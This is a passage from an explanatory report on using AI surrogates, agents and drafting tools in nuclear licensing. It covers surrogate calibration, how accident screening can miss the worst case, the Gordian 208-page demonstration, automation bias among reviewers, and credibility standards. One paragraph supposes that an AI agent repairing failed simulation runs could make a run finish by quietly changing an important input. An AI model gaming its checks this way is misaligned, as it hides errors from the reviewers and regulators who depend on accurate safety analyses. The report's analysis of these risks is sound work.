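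Yao and colleagues also ran the whole calibration with Flownex itself, which is the best available check on the surrogate. The two calibrations agreed closely. The flow resistance coefficient was 2.762 × 10⁻⁵ with Flownex and 2.760 × 10⁻⁵ with the surrogate, and the heater power, the least certain input, differed by only about a tenth of its standard deviation. The calibrated model also did well on a separate steady-state test, where the measured flow had been outside the model's 90 percent range before calibration.

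Most licensing studies wouldn't have that check, because the surrogate is built to avoid the direct calibration. Calibration took 332 processor-hours with Flownex and about 0.1 with the surrogate. The second figure can't include the 800 Flownex runs, which at 6 to 15 minutes each come to 80 to 200 hours. For a single calibration, the surrogate therefore probably cuts computing time by a factor of two to four, although it can be reused with almost no further computation.

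The calculation lumps the surrogate's error into a general term for the mismatch between model and data, and Yao and colleagues list a better treatment as future work. This could affect a safety margin. If a surrogate made a coefficient look better known than it is, the analyst would draw the inputs for all 59 runs of the validated code from too narrow a range.

Parameter values can also be wrong even when the fit is good. In the NACIE calibration, greater heat loss combined with a less conductive gap gave nearly the same temperatures as lower heat loss combined with a more conductive gap.

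### Choosing which accidents to run

When a surrogate picks which accidents a code will run, nobody sees what the code would have calculated for the others. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

An analyst has 5,000 variations of a pipe break, and the code takes an hour to run each one. The analyst uses a surrogate to rank them all by predicted temperature, then runs the top 20 in the code. The surrogate's predictions follow a bell curve with a mean of 1750 °F and a standard deviation of 110 °F, so the top 20 are the cases with predictions above about 2042 °F. The code's highest result for those 20 is 2110 °F, 90 °F below the limit.

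For 4,940 of the cases, the surrogate is accurate to within 20 °F. In the other 60, steam flow through the core briefly stalls. The surrogate smooths over this sudden change and predicts a peak temperature 200 °F too low. The worst of these cases would reach 2230 °F in the code, but the surrogate predicts 2030 °F and ranks it about 27th, so the analyst never runs the code on it.

The analyst reports a peak of 2110 °F from a validated code, and an inspector who repeated all 20 runs would get the same results. But according to the same code, the plant fails by 30 °F. The surrogate's average error doesn't reveal the problem either. If its typical error in the ordinary cases is 10 °F, the average over all 5,000 is only about 12 °F.

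Errors of this size are realistic. In the Korean severe-accident study, about 9 percent of the predictions that passed the screen still had seriously wrong temperatures or timing.

The simplest remedy is to run more cases from the list. Running the top 100 would catch the worst case and take 80 more hours. But if the surrogate had underpredicted its peak by 300 °F instead of 200 °F, it would have ranked about 255th, and the analyst would still have missed it.

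A random audit looks for faults in the surrogate instead of looking for the worst case. Suppose the analyst picks 250 of the remaining 4,980 cases at random, runs them in the code and compares the results with the predictions. The chance that these include the worst case is only 5 percent. But the chance that they include at least one of the 60 bad predictions is

1 − (1 − 250/4980)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

and on average they will include three. A 200 °F error is easy to spot when the others are below 20 °F. The analyst can then run every case that might beat the current peak if the surrogate's prediction were 200 °F too low, which means every case with a prediction above 1910 °F. There are about 365 of them, including the worst.

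| Method | Code runs (hours) | Outcome in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 | Misses the worst case |
| Top 100 | 100 | Finds it, but would miss it if the error were 300 °F |
| Top 20 and 250 at random | 270 | 95% chance of revealing the fault, 5% chance of hitting the worst case |
| The same, then every case predicted above 1910 °F | About 600 | Finds the worst case if the audit revealed the fault |
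| All cases | 5,000 | Finds the worst case |

The audit and follow-up use 30 times as many runs as the original plan, but only about an eighth as many as running everything. They work better here than they would in practice, because all 60 errors are the same size. Real errors vary, and the three that an audit finds probably won't include the largest, so the analyst should allow for a bigger one. A clean audit is weak evidence against rare faults. If only one case were bad, 250 random runs would miss it 95 percent of the time.

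The analyst could also skip the surrogate and run 59 cases at random. The highest temperature among them would be a 95/95 bound, but up to 250 of the 5,000 cases could still be hotter, so this approach isn't good enough for finding the most severe break.

### Preparing inputs and linking codes

A plant code's input file gives the plant's dimensions, materials and starting conditions, along with the model options. *AutoSAM* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes input files for SAM, Argonne National Laboratory's plant code for advanced reactors. The NRC uses SAM in its licensing work. According to *AutoSAM*, mistakes in an input file can lead to non-conservative safety margins.

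Language models were bad at this kind of work until recently. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in May 2025, where 14 teams tried language models on fission and fusion problems. The models were good at planning how to connect several codes, but no team got production-ready code. Teams working with restricted programs such as SCALE and MCNP couldn't get a working input file, partly because the models had no access to those programs. Less than a year later, *AutoMOOSE* (2026) described an agent that takes a materials simulation from a written request to a numerical result and can diagnose and correct failed runs.

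This progress makes the remaining errors harder to see. The dangerous input file is one that runs normally but describes the wrong plant, since a file that crashes the code leaves nobody with a result to rely on. An agent that is good at repairing crashes removes the obvious failures first, and it might get a difficult run to finish by changing an input that matters, such as how fast a valve closes.

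The University of Wyoming and Idaho National Laboratory plan a more limited role for a language model. With $906,382 from the Department of Energy, they are modeling how heat moves through nuclear fuel, which the old fuel codes got wrong. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads the project, told the news site Cowboy State Daily that the language model will link established programs, move data between them and catch common errors, but will not invent physics or make decisions. Her group tests its AI tools on calculations whose answers it already knows.

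These limits protect the equations inside each program but not the data that pass between them. Suppose a fuel rod produces 10 kilowatts per meter on average and 15 at its hottest point, and the language model passes the average to the fuel code. With the conductivity of the used fuel in the earlier example, the code calculates that the center of the pellet is about 330 °C hotter than its surface. At the hottest point, the difference should be about 500 °C. Neither code reports an error, because both have worked correctly. A check that total power matches on both sides would also pass, because averaging doesn't change the total.

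A test with a known answer would catch this mistake if the power in the test varied along the rod. Such tests are useful, but they mostly catch mistakes that someone anticipated. The project depends on people checking the output to catch the rest. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory said AI gets an expert perhaps 70 to 90 percent of the way, and that the expert is ultimately responsible.

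### Writing and speeding up code

Changes to a physics code are often easier to check than a new input file, because the old version's results are available for comparison. In February 2026, Idaho National Laboratory and NVIDIA announced plans to speed up several of the laboratory's codes with graphics processors, as part of the PROMETHEUS project. According to POWER, these include BISON for fuel, Griffin for neutrons and Pronghorn for coolant flow, along with MOOSE, the software framework they are built on.

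Whether people or AI tools adapt such a code, the new version should reproduce the old results almost exactly. A 10 °F difference would be a good result for a surrogate, but in a faster copy of the same code it would probably indicate a bug. Tiny differences are normal because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order. They can grow if, for example, a calculated pressure is almost exactly at the value that opens a valve, so developers need to find the cause of any large difference before accepting it.

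The comparison covers only the conditions tested, and ordinary test cases may never use a code's formulas for rare situations. An AI tool that writes both the new code and its tests could also build the same misunderstanding into both. Developers still need problems with exact solutions and comparisons with experiments, which don't have that weakness.

### A learned relation inside the code

Researchers at Argonne are adding a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to SAM. The transformer calculates the effects of turbulence, which SAM's simpler formulas often represent poorly. In the laboratory's announcement, carried by AZoM, Argonne's Rui Hu said that with AI the team can be "as accurate as the complex methods and as fast as the simple methods". The announcement reports high accuracy but gives no error figures. The team plans to simulate whole power plants with the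 model next.

Abulawi, Hu and colleagues tested a different network in SAM, and one result shows a limit to such claims. They gave SAM the eddy viscosity from the detailed simulation, which is what a perfect network would have predicted. The velocities were still wrong by 18.8 percent on average, because SAM's mesh was too coarse. With about 3.4 times as many mesh elements, the error fell to 4.3 percent. So no turbulence model of this kind could have made SAM, running on the coarse mesh, as accurate as the detailed code for that reactor. The test covered a molten salt reactor without heating, so it doesn't show how large the errors would be in other designs or how they would affect temperatures.

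SAM still solves the conservation equations and the program caps the network's output, but neither does much to reveal a wrong value. The simulation completed all 169 time steps without a failed solution, even though the eddy viscosity was off by about 30 percent at the end.

When a neural network supplies a relation inside a code, its error becomes part of the code's answer, and no later calculation checks the relation the way a code checks a proposed core design. The network therefore needs the same evidence as any other closure relation, including comparisons with experiments and an estimate of its uncertainty. *Bayesian optimized deep ensemble for uncertainty quantification of deep neural networks* (2024) addresses uncertainty estimation for a learned eddy viscosity in SAM, applied to sodium-cooled reactors. An analyst could include such an estimate in a 95/95 bound by using a different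 network from the ensemble in each of the 59 runs. The bound would then account for network error only to the extent that the networks disagree.

### Would faster codes make surrogates unnecessary?

For some jobs, a faster physics code would remove the need for a surrogate. Running all 5,000 cases in the screening example takes about two days on 100 processors. If graphics processors made the code ten times as fast, the run would take about five hours, and nobody would need a surrogate to pick 20 of the cases. Where possible, speeding up the code is better than any audit of a surrogate, because it doesn't add a surrogate's error.

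But analysts tend to find uses for extra speed. A separate 95/95 bound for each of the 5,000 cases would require 295,000 runs, which would take about 12 days even with the faster code. Graphics processors also help most when a simulation has many cells to calculate at once, so a plant code with a few hundred volumes may gain much less than a detailed flow simulation. Users of a commercial program such as Flownex can't adapt it themselves because they don't have the source code.

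Besides being faster, Yao and colleagues' surrogate let them calculate exactly how its output responds to a small change in each input. Flownex doesn't provide this information. With it, 8,000 calibration steps were equivalent to about 5,500 independent samples, compared with about 800 without it.

The Department of Energy evidently expects to need both surrogates and faster simulation, since its wider AI program includes both. Faster codes would at least make surrogates safer to use, because developers could do more training runs and larger audits.

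PROMETHEUS also has a much bigger goal than speeding up codes. The laboratory's director, John Wagner, told Congress in January that AI systems would design, analyze, manufacture and operate a reactor "with minimal human intervention". The department selected the project for funding in July. It has 32 partners, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support*, and the Oden Institute at the University of Texas describes it as a $60 million effort, subject to appropriations.

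Supporting uses of a surrogate that are fairly safe separately could become dangerous when combined in one project. Suppose the same surrogate guides the design search and then picks which accidents to run in the validated physics code. The search will favor designs whose worst accidents the surrogate underestimates, because those designs look safest. The surrogate will then rank those accidents too low to be picked, so the code won't check them. Engineers could prevent this by freezing the design first, then choosing accidents with a separately trained surrogate and adding others at random as an audit.

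Samantha Fowler, a Wyoming resident who follows nuclear development there, asked Cowboy State Daily what would stop AI's role from expanding once people rely on it for smaller things. Her concern seems reasonable given the plans for PROMETHEUS. A team that adds one AI tool at a time may never review the whole chain, even if it tests each tool well. Whenever it automates another step, it should again check what would happen if an output were wrong.

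## Can human reviewers catch what the AI gets wrong?

Nearly every plan to use AI in nuclear licensing relies on an expert to check the output. The check protects the public only if the expert would notice a serious error and could stop the document that contains it. A reviewer can sign the form without being able to do both. An effective review requires enough skill to do the work without the AI, access to the evidence behind the output, time to examine it, and the authority to reject it even if that delays the project.

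### What counts as checking

Suppose a physics code calculates a peak cladding temperature of 2210 °F for an accident, which is 10 °F over the limit, and an AI tool drafting the report writes 2120 °F. An engineer who checks only whether the report is plausible will probably accept the number, because 2120 °F is an ordinary result for this accident. A reviewer who checks 20 of the report's 200 numbers at random has a 10 percent chance of picking that one. A reviewer who reruns the code, or compares every number with the code's output files, will find the mistake.

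Some kinds of review protect much better than others. Reading for plausibility catches errors that look strange to an expert, such as a temperature of 21,200 °F. It works badly on language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right. It also works badly on surrogates. In the earlier screening example, the surrogate's wrong prediction of 2030 °F looked as reasonable as the correct 2230 °F.

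Checking a sample tells a reviewer more about the tool than about a particular document. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, recommends roughly 3/q clean audits on the same kind of task before anyone skips review, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. The arithmetic is the same as for the 59 code runs. A reviewer would need about 300 clean pages to show that fewer than 1 page in 100 has a serious error, assuming the auditor never misses one.

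Recomputing a number is the strongest way to check it, as the NRC does in its confirmatory calculations. But recomputing won't reveal an accident that the report left out. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to list the relevant accidents before seeing the AI's list.

### 208 pages in a day

In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had produced 208 pages of license-application text in one day. The department said this work typically takes a team four to six weeks. Gordian runs on Microsoft's cloud, and Idaho and Argonne National Laboratories also took part.

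The text concerned a generic high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Experts had already written a preliminary safety analysis for it in the format the department uses when it authorizes reactors itself. Gordian converted this analysis into chapter 5 of an NRC application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The team also gave Gordian two related safety analyses and access to the NRC's document library and federal regulations. Gordian retrieves passages from these sources before it writes, which makes it less likely to invent facts. Experts wrote detailed instructions that required Gordian to cite its sources, specified what each section needed and included routines for Gordian to check its own work.

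The department's announcement mentions one unnamed expert reviewer, who looked at accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, but Everstar (2026) referred to "expert reviewers". A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the reviewer found the results "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is usually the first issued version of a document, which engineers expect to correct in later versions. The comment is therefore praise for a first draft, and we can't tell from it how many mistakes the draft contained.

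The one-day figure covers only the drafting, and neither announcement gives an error rate or says how long the review took. The department was still developing a scoring rubric for the tool. At 15 minutes a page, one person would need 52 hours to review 208 pages. At an hour a page, the review would take 208 hours, or about five working weeks. If the usual team has three people, drafting by hand takes 480 to 720 hours, so the tool may well save a lot of time even with the slower review.

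Gordian also flagged information that was missing, derived or inconsistent across its source documents. The spokesperson said the draft was incomplete because preliminary safety analyses are incomplete, and that the tool could find problems that several rounds of human review might miss. That is an advantage, since people are bad at finding contradictions between long documents. But the public accounts don't list the gaps, and nobody can tell what the tool overlooked without searching the sources independently.

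The spokesperson acknowledged that the tool needed refinement in telling safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a reactor's fuel normally stays below 1250 °C and must not exceed 1600 °C in an accident. A draft that gave 1600 °C as the top of the normal range would describe a plant that could use up its whole accident margin in ordinary operation. Both numbers would appear in the source documents, so the citation would be genuine, and the sentence would read normally. Deciding which number is the safety limit requires inference from context, although the department's announcement describes Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred".

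The Energy Department planned an AI "reviewing agent" to check drafts against NRC guidance, a pilot using approved safety documents from willing companies, and a formal working group with the NRC. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* names the NRC as a collaborator in the demonstration, but the department's announcement does not. Neither mentions an NRC review of the 208 pages.

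Meanwhile, NuScale Power (2026), which has an NRC-certified small reactor design, announced in November that it was expanding its use of Gordian after a pilot. The tool will now support licensing, quality assurance and several other areas. NuScale reported efficiency gains but gave no figures for time or errors. If a company used the same tool to write and check a document, the tool could easily miss the same mistake both times.

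### Is writing the safety argument part of the safety work?

Users of these tools say that experts remain responsible and gain time for analysis. The department says that experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. José Reyes, NuScale's co-founder and chief technology officer, said Gordian handles time-consuming tasks so that staff can focus on "the engineering and decisions that move projects forward". Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, told a symposium in March that experts are there "the whole time" and always validate the outputs. Much of the work in a license application is reformatting and cross-referencing, and doing that by hand seems unlikely to help an engineer understand a reactor better.

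The main opposing case comes from *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. The institute says that Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf both support nuclear energy. They argue that the purpose of licensing is to make sure the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them, and that the document is only a means to that end. Engineers gain much of that understanding by identifying hazards, comparing designs and working out why the plant is safe. If a language model writes the safety argument for them, a company could have a complete application that nobody has thought through.

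The NRC's advisory committee asked whether X-energy's reactor would stay shut down without control rods. Even if an AI tool had written that part of the application perfectly, X-energy would still have needed someone who could answer the committee's questions.

Guerra and Khlaaf also think that AI assistance would probably slow the work, because a reviewer would have to check every statement in convincing text that might contain subtle errors. They cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 percent and a 2025 NASA review by Graydon and Lehman that found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly generate safety arguments.

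Some of this evidence is outdated. For instance, GPT-4o's score of under 50 percent on short factual questions is weak evidence of how a late-2026 model that retrieves text from source documents would perform. The point about understanding still holds, because it doesn't depend on how accurate the model is.

Neither the department nor Everstar seems to have answered Guerra and Khlaaf directly. One possible reply is that experts had already written the safety analysis used in the demonstration, and Gordian only converted it. That is a good answer for conversions but a poor one for tools that write the original analysis, and the department's longer-term plans include generating preliminary safety analyses.

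In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute has since gone further and called for a federal ban on generative AI in permitting. The argument doesn't support a ban that broad, because it would also stop companies from using AI to find contradictions between documents, a use that doesn't replace anyone's reasoning about safety.

### How often people miss the errors

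Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount other evidence. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong. Adam Stein reviews the evidence for the nuclear field in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026). Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, wants regulators to use AI but considers automation bias a hazard they need to manage.

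The best numbers come from a randomized study, cited by Stein, in which clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice barely helped, leaving accuracy 9.1 points below the baseline. On these figures, an AI adviser would improve average accuracy if it gave bad advice in fewer than about one case in five. But a better average isn't enough for a safety reviewer if it comes with new errors in the most dangerous cases.

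*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts notice mistakes in AI output. The experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted mistakes in some of the ratings. They caught 44 percent of the mistakes and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. Larger mistakes were easier to catch, but the experts still missed 45 percent of the largest.

Nuclear engineers may not have the same rates, but if they did, and 10 of Gordian's 208 pages had contained a serious error, a reviewer would have caught four or five of them and objected to about 20 sound pages. Most objections would be mistaken, so a busy manager might start to ignore them. An auditor who catches 44 percent of errors would need to find no serious errors in about 680 pages, instead of 300, to show that fewer than 1 in 100 has one.

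The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions if they had a favorable view of AI or if a correction took extra work. Correcting a license application can mean repeating an accident analysis, which takes much more work than changing a label.

In the closest recent experiment in engineering, 34 computer engineering students looked for flaws in software requirements with and without ChatGPT (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*). Their detection scores were about 8 percent lower with ChatGPT, and it saved no significant time. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the lower scores may be due to chance, and the students used models from 2024 and 2025. More worryingly, students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12 percent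 between sessions, compared with 7 percent for those who started with it. A regulator that gives AI tools to new staff might therefore be slower to develop the experts it needs to supervise those tools.

There is also evidence that studies of this kind exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias used online workers, who had little reason to check the AI carefully. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic tasks from their own field. Stein concludes that expertise reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

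### Giving the reviewer better tools

AI can also help people find errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gave eight reviewers an hour to find false statements planted in an AI-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, or one in total. The four who could also question an AI auditor with access to the full research record found an average of 3.5 each. With only four reviewers in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

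Auditing worked much better with access to the research record. In a separate test with no human reviewers, the best AI auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 at spotting altered claims when it had the record, and 0.268 when it had only the report. The department's planned reviewing agent would therefore probably be much more useful if it could open the calculations behind a draft instead of only comparing the text with NRC guidance.

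In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven missed errors were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms. A nuclear reviewing tool with the same weakness would help least with ranking phenomena, where omissions are already hard to catch.

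### From clinics to reactor licensing

None of these experiments tested people who review nuclear calculations, and Stein acknowledges that direct evidence on AI-assisted nuclear review is limited. Control-room research is closer in subject, but it studies a different task from review. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), for example, examined different levels of automation for operators, who diagnose and respond to events in a running plant.

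License reviewers have months, work in several layers and must justify their conclusions in writing. Less time pressure should help, although *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. Stein warns that slow work has its own risks, because after months of correct outputs reviewers may check less, lose their skills or assume that a colleague has done the checking. If two reviewers each caught 44 percent of errors independently, 31 percent would get past both. If they tended to miss the same errors, up to 56 percent could. In one experiment that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag.

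The medical results probably apply least to individual numbers, because a reviewer can check a temperature by recomputing it, which isn't possible with a diagnosis. The main danger with numbers is that a reviewer trusts the tool and doesn't check. The results apply more directly to judgments, such as whether an assumption is pessimistic enough or whether an old experiment resembles the new reactor.

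### Time to check

It is hard to establish whether NRC staff have time for independent checks. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) count more than 25 new NRC rulemakings resulting from a 2025 executive order, while the agency is still implementing two earlier reform laws. They recommend giving key offices enough staff but warn that too much restructuring can make the agency less efficient.

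Guerra and Khlaaf also describe an earlier overload at the NRC's predecessor. During the 1960s, its licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by only half, so each employee had about four times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. That overload caused delays, but they fear that the approval timelines in recent executive orders will instead pressure regulators to depart from established safety processes.

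The NRC is already moving faster in some cases. In October it accepted General Matter's application for a uranium enrichment plant in "roughly half the normal amount of time", according to the company (WKMS, *Federal agency accepts license application for General Matter's uranium enrichment operation*, 2026). Acceptance only starts the technical review, so the faster acceptance doesn't show that the staff are checking less.

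AI could ease or worsen the shortage of time. The Department of Energy cites a study suggesting that AI could cut both drafting time and regulatory review cycles by as much as 50 percent. Reviews would improve if the NRC saved that time on clerical work and used some of it for independent calculations, but they would probably get worse if it used all the savings to meet deadlines while applicants submitted more pages.

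Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an initial view on conclusions that affect safety before seeing the AI's output. One named person should answer for each judgment. Experiments have found that people who feel personally accountable make fewer of these errors, but that following a procedure doesn't have the same effect. Staff should also do some reviews without AI to keep their skills.

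Perhaps the most useful recommendation is to plant errors in real review work and record how many the reviewers catch. This would give the NRC a figure for its own staff, rather than a guess based on studies of clinicians and students. The tests would have to continue for some time, since catching 9 of 20 planted errors is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 23 to 68 percent. They should include omissions and track what happens after a reviewer objects, because a reviewer may find an error but lack the authority to stop a manager from leaving it in to meet a deadline.

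## What would a surrogate have to show to carry a safety conclusion?

People who disagree about surrogates could still agree on how to test them. Those who would base decisions only on physics codes can name the evidence that would change their minds, which advocates of faster adoption can then try to supply. Engineers have not yet agreed on a list of such evidence. In *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) trained a network to imitate simulations of airflow past a wing section, and noted that evidence for a surrogate's credibility did not yet have a standard form.

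### A framework built from axioms

ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, recently made such a standard its priority. Joshua Kaizer of the NRC, who proposed the axiom-based framework described earlier, chairs the subcommittee. His framework would apply to a surrogate for cladding temperature but not to a language model that drafts a license application.

Kaizer presented the framework without a written paper, and the abstract of *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* doesn't list the axioms. People outside the subcommittee therefore can't yet apply the framework from the abstract or check whether the axioms are complete.

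An axiom might be, for example, that the tests cover the conditions in which analysts will use the model (this example is not one of Kaizer's). The framework's weak point is that a developer has to demonstrate each axiom only "reasonably". Two reviewers could accept the same axioms and disagree about whether 100 test cases demonstrate one of them, so the framework will still need judgment or numerical thresholds.

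### Which demands carry over from a code

In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) give much more practical detail, adapting existing standards for physics-based simulation into 16 recommendations. They name nuclear engineering among the fields where a model's failure could have severe consequences. They treat trust as a matter of degree and let the people who will rely on the model decide how accurate it must be.

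Most of what the NRC expects of a code carries over, but several demands need a new form.

| Demand | Physics code | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | Accident, plant and figures of merit | The same, with the range of every input |
| Verify the program | Compare with exact solutions on finer and finer meshes | Retrain with more data and different samples, and see how the error changes |
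| Record the sources | Origin and limits of each closure relation | Every training case, including failed and discarded ones |
| Test independently | Experiments not used for fitting | The same, plus code runs kept out of training and tuning |
| Stay within limits | The manual states them | Software checks every input and flags unfamiliar combinations |
| Control changes | Freeze the version and reassess after a change | Treat each retrained network as a new model |

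Of the checks applied to physics codes, verification transfers least well to surrogates. For a code, theory predicts how fast the error should fall as the mesh cells get smaller. Most neural networks have no equivalent theory. If doubling the training data cuts a network's error from 20 °C to 15 °C, the developer can't tell from theory whether 15 °C is right or a sign of a bug. The error also often stops falling because training has settled on a poor solution. Jakeman and colleagues suggest a partial substitute, in which the developer generates artificial data from a network with known parameters, trains a second network on those data and checks whether it reproduces the first network's predictions. Some simpler surrogates, including Gaussian processes, do have known convergence rates, which is an argument for using them where they are accurate enough.

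The history of the data matters more for a surrogate than for a physics code. Suppose a developer plans 1,000 simulations and 30 crash, mostly the ones with the most violent boiling. If the developer drops those 30, the surrogate may have a very low error on the other 970, but it will have had almost no training data on the accidents that most need analyzing. Jakeman and colleagues therefore want developers to record how they handled missing and abnormal results, and to preserve the scripts they used.

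Keeping test data independent is also harder than it sounds, because data used to train the network, choose its size and settings, or calibrate its physical inputs can't also serve as an independent test. Jakeman and colleagues use the example of a model of a glacier in Greenland. The analyst calibrates friction under the ice with measured surface speeds, then validates the model against a different quantity, the recent retreat of the line where the ice starts to float, before predicting how much ice the glacier will lose by 2100. The reactor equivalent would be to calibrate with one set of test rigs and validate with another. The uncertainty estimate needs its own test, and Kirsch has since held several points out of a surrogate's training data for this purpose.

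Publishing the random seed, data and software versions lets a reviewer reproduce a network and confirm that the developer reported it honestly. The network may still have scored well only because of a lucky seed, so the developer also has to train it several times and report how much the results vary, as the Korean severe-accident team did.

Retraining can change a network's answers for any input, so the developer must repeat the tests each time, preferably with new data. Suppose a faulty network has a 5 percent chance of passing the tests by luck. If a developer retrains ten times, every version is faulty, and the test results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

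The recommendations don't solve the problem of extrapolation. Jakeman and colleagues report progress for hybrid models, in which reliable equations surround a less reliable learned part. For fully machine-learned models, they say estimating the error from a wrong model structure still needs significant research. A developer can document everything properly and still have no sound error bound outside the tested conditions.

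### What the NRC accepted in 2000

The NRC has already accepted the use of data-driven models for one safety-related task, though a much easier one than accident analysis. Plants measure important pressures, levels and flows with several sensors each, and technicians traditionally calibrated every sensor at each refueling. Fewer than 5 percent of the sensors needed correction, according to *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, a 2006 contractor's report for the NRC. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which works for the power industry, proposed using software to find the sensors that had drifted.

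One of its two methods averages the readings of sensors that agree with each other. The other learns patterns from past plant data and estimates what each sensor should read. A sensor whose reading is too far from its estimate needs calibration.

EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) reprints the NRC staff's evaluation of July 24, 2000, which found four inherent deficiencies in on-line monitoring. The software checks a sensor only at the plant's current operating point, not at the value where the sensor would have to trigger a shutdown. Its estimate of the correct reading is less accurate than a calibrated test signal and can't be traced to a national standard. Technicians also inspect the instruments less often.

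The staff nevertheless accepted the concept. They agreed with EPRI that the estimates were accurate enough for this use, and that quarterly monitoring gives more assurance over an operating cycle than one calibration per refueling. The V.C. Summer plant had used the technique for eight years, and EPRI had studied about 6,700 calibrations from 18 plants. The study found that sensors measuring the same quantity did not tend to drift together. Software that compares those sensors with one another could miss a drift they all shared.

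The approval came with 14 requirements for any plant that wanted to calibrate less often. Several would suit a surrogate for accident analysis:

- The owner must bound every uncertainty that the method adds and account for it.
- A reading that the software accepts must give 95/95 confidence that the sensor has drifted no more than the safety calculation assumes.
- Sensors that normally sit at the top or bottom of their range are excluded unless the owner can justify including them.
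- The software falls under the plant's quality assurance program, and the owner must control changes to it.
- Before each scheduled use, the owner must test the software with input signals of known accuracy.

The owner must also calibrate at least one sensor in each group every fuel cycle, and every sensor at least once every eight years. At a typical four-loop Westinghouse plant, this schedule would reduce the minimum number of calibrations per cycle from 67 to 23.

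EPRI proposed to cover the uncertainty added by monitoring with an allowance the plant already had. Suppose the calculation behind a shutdown setting allows a sensor to drift by 1.5 percent of its range, and monitoring adds an uncertainty of 0.5 percent. With simple subtraction, the owner would act when the apparent drift reached 1 percent, and the shutdown setting could stay the same.

The staff approved the concept without reviewing either algorithm, so each owner had to show that its software met the requirements. In December 2002, more than two years after the approval, Argonne was still developing the uncertainty analysis for the pattern-learning method.

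The NRC commissioned NUREG/CR-6895, three volumes of technical background for its reviewers, which Hines (2009) introduces in *On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Extension*. The first volume, the 2006 report, covers neural networks as well as the methods EPRI had proposed. It lists assumptions that owners would have to check, including that the training data are free of errors and cover the plant's future operating range. The NRC did not endorse any of the methods it covers. At the agency's 2025 workshop, Dennis said that the evaluation from 2000 and these volumes still inform its approach to modern AI.

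Britain had a similar test. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *The Sizewell B experience*, engineers had to identify the uncertainties that monitoring adds, quantify them to the regulator's satisfaction and show that they don't increase risk.

The precedent weakens any claim that the NRC will not let a learned model influence a safety-related decision. It offers little support beyond that, because monitoring has safeguards that accident analysis lacks. If the monitoring software misses a drifting sensor, a technician will find the drift at the next calibration, and the other sensors in the group probably still work. The software also operates in conditions the plant has experienced many times. A surrogate's mistakes about a pipe break could remain in the safety analysis for decades. The closest substitute for calibration would be to run the physics code on some cases every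 time the analysis changes.

### A mock application

*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a review that Argonne and Sandia National Laboratories recently rehearsed with the NRC. Argonne wrote a mock application and Sandia evaluated it. The application covered software that diagnoses faults in a system that removes impurities from liquid sodium, which some advanced reactors use as coolant. The software compares sensor readings with a calibrated physics model and ranks the possible faults by probability, so the exercise didn't test a neural network that replaces a physics code.

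Sandia first checked whether the application was ready for review, using four levels of maturity in each of five areas: performance, robustness, transparency, security and usability. Usability includes the risk that users will trust the system too much. For performance, a developer's tests on a broad benchmark are enough for level 2, but level 4 requires tests with the end user and a strong estimate of uncertainty.

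The evaluators then asked the sort of questions an NRC reviewer might send to an applicant. They asked how Argonne had divided its data for training, tuning and testing, how accuracy varied with each input, how operators would decide that the model needed recalibration, and how Argonne had checked its uncertainty estimates. These questions overlap heavily with the recommendations from Jakeman and colleagues, which is mildly encouraging because one group was evaluating a monitoring system and the other was writing about simulation in general.

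The exercise did not determine how accurate the model had to be. Vilim and colleagues leave that to future work, saying the required accuracy should be based on how the model affects the safety of the system. For accident analysis, engineers can already derive the required accuracy from the margin to the limit.

### Fitting the error into the margin

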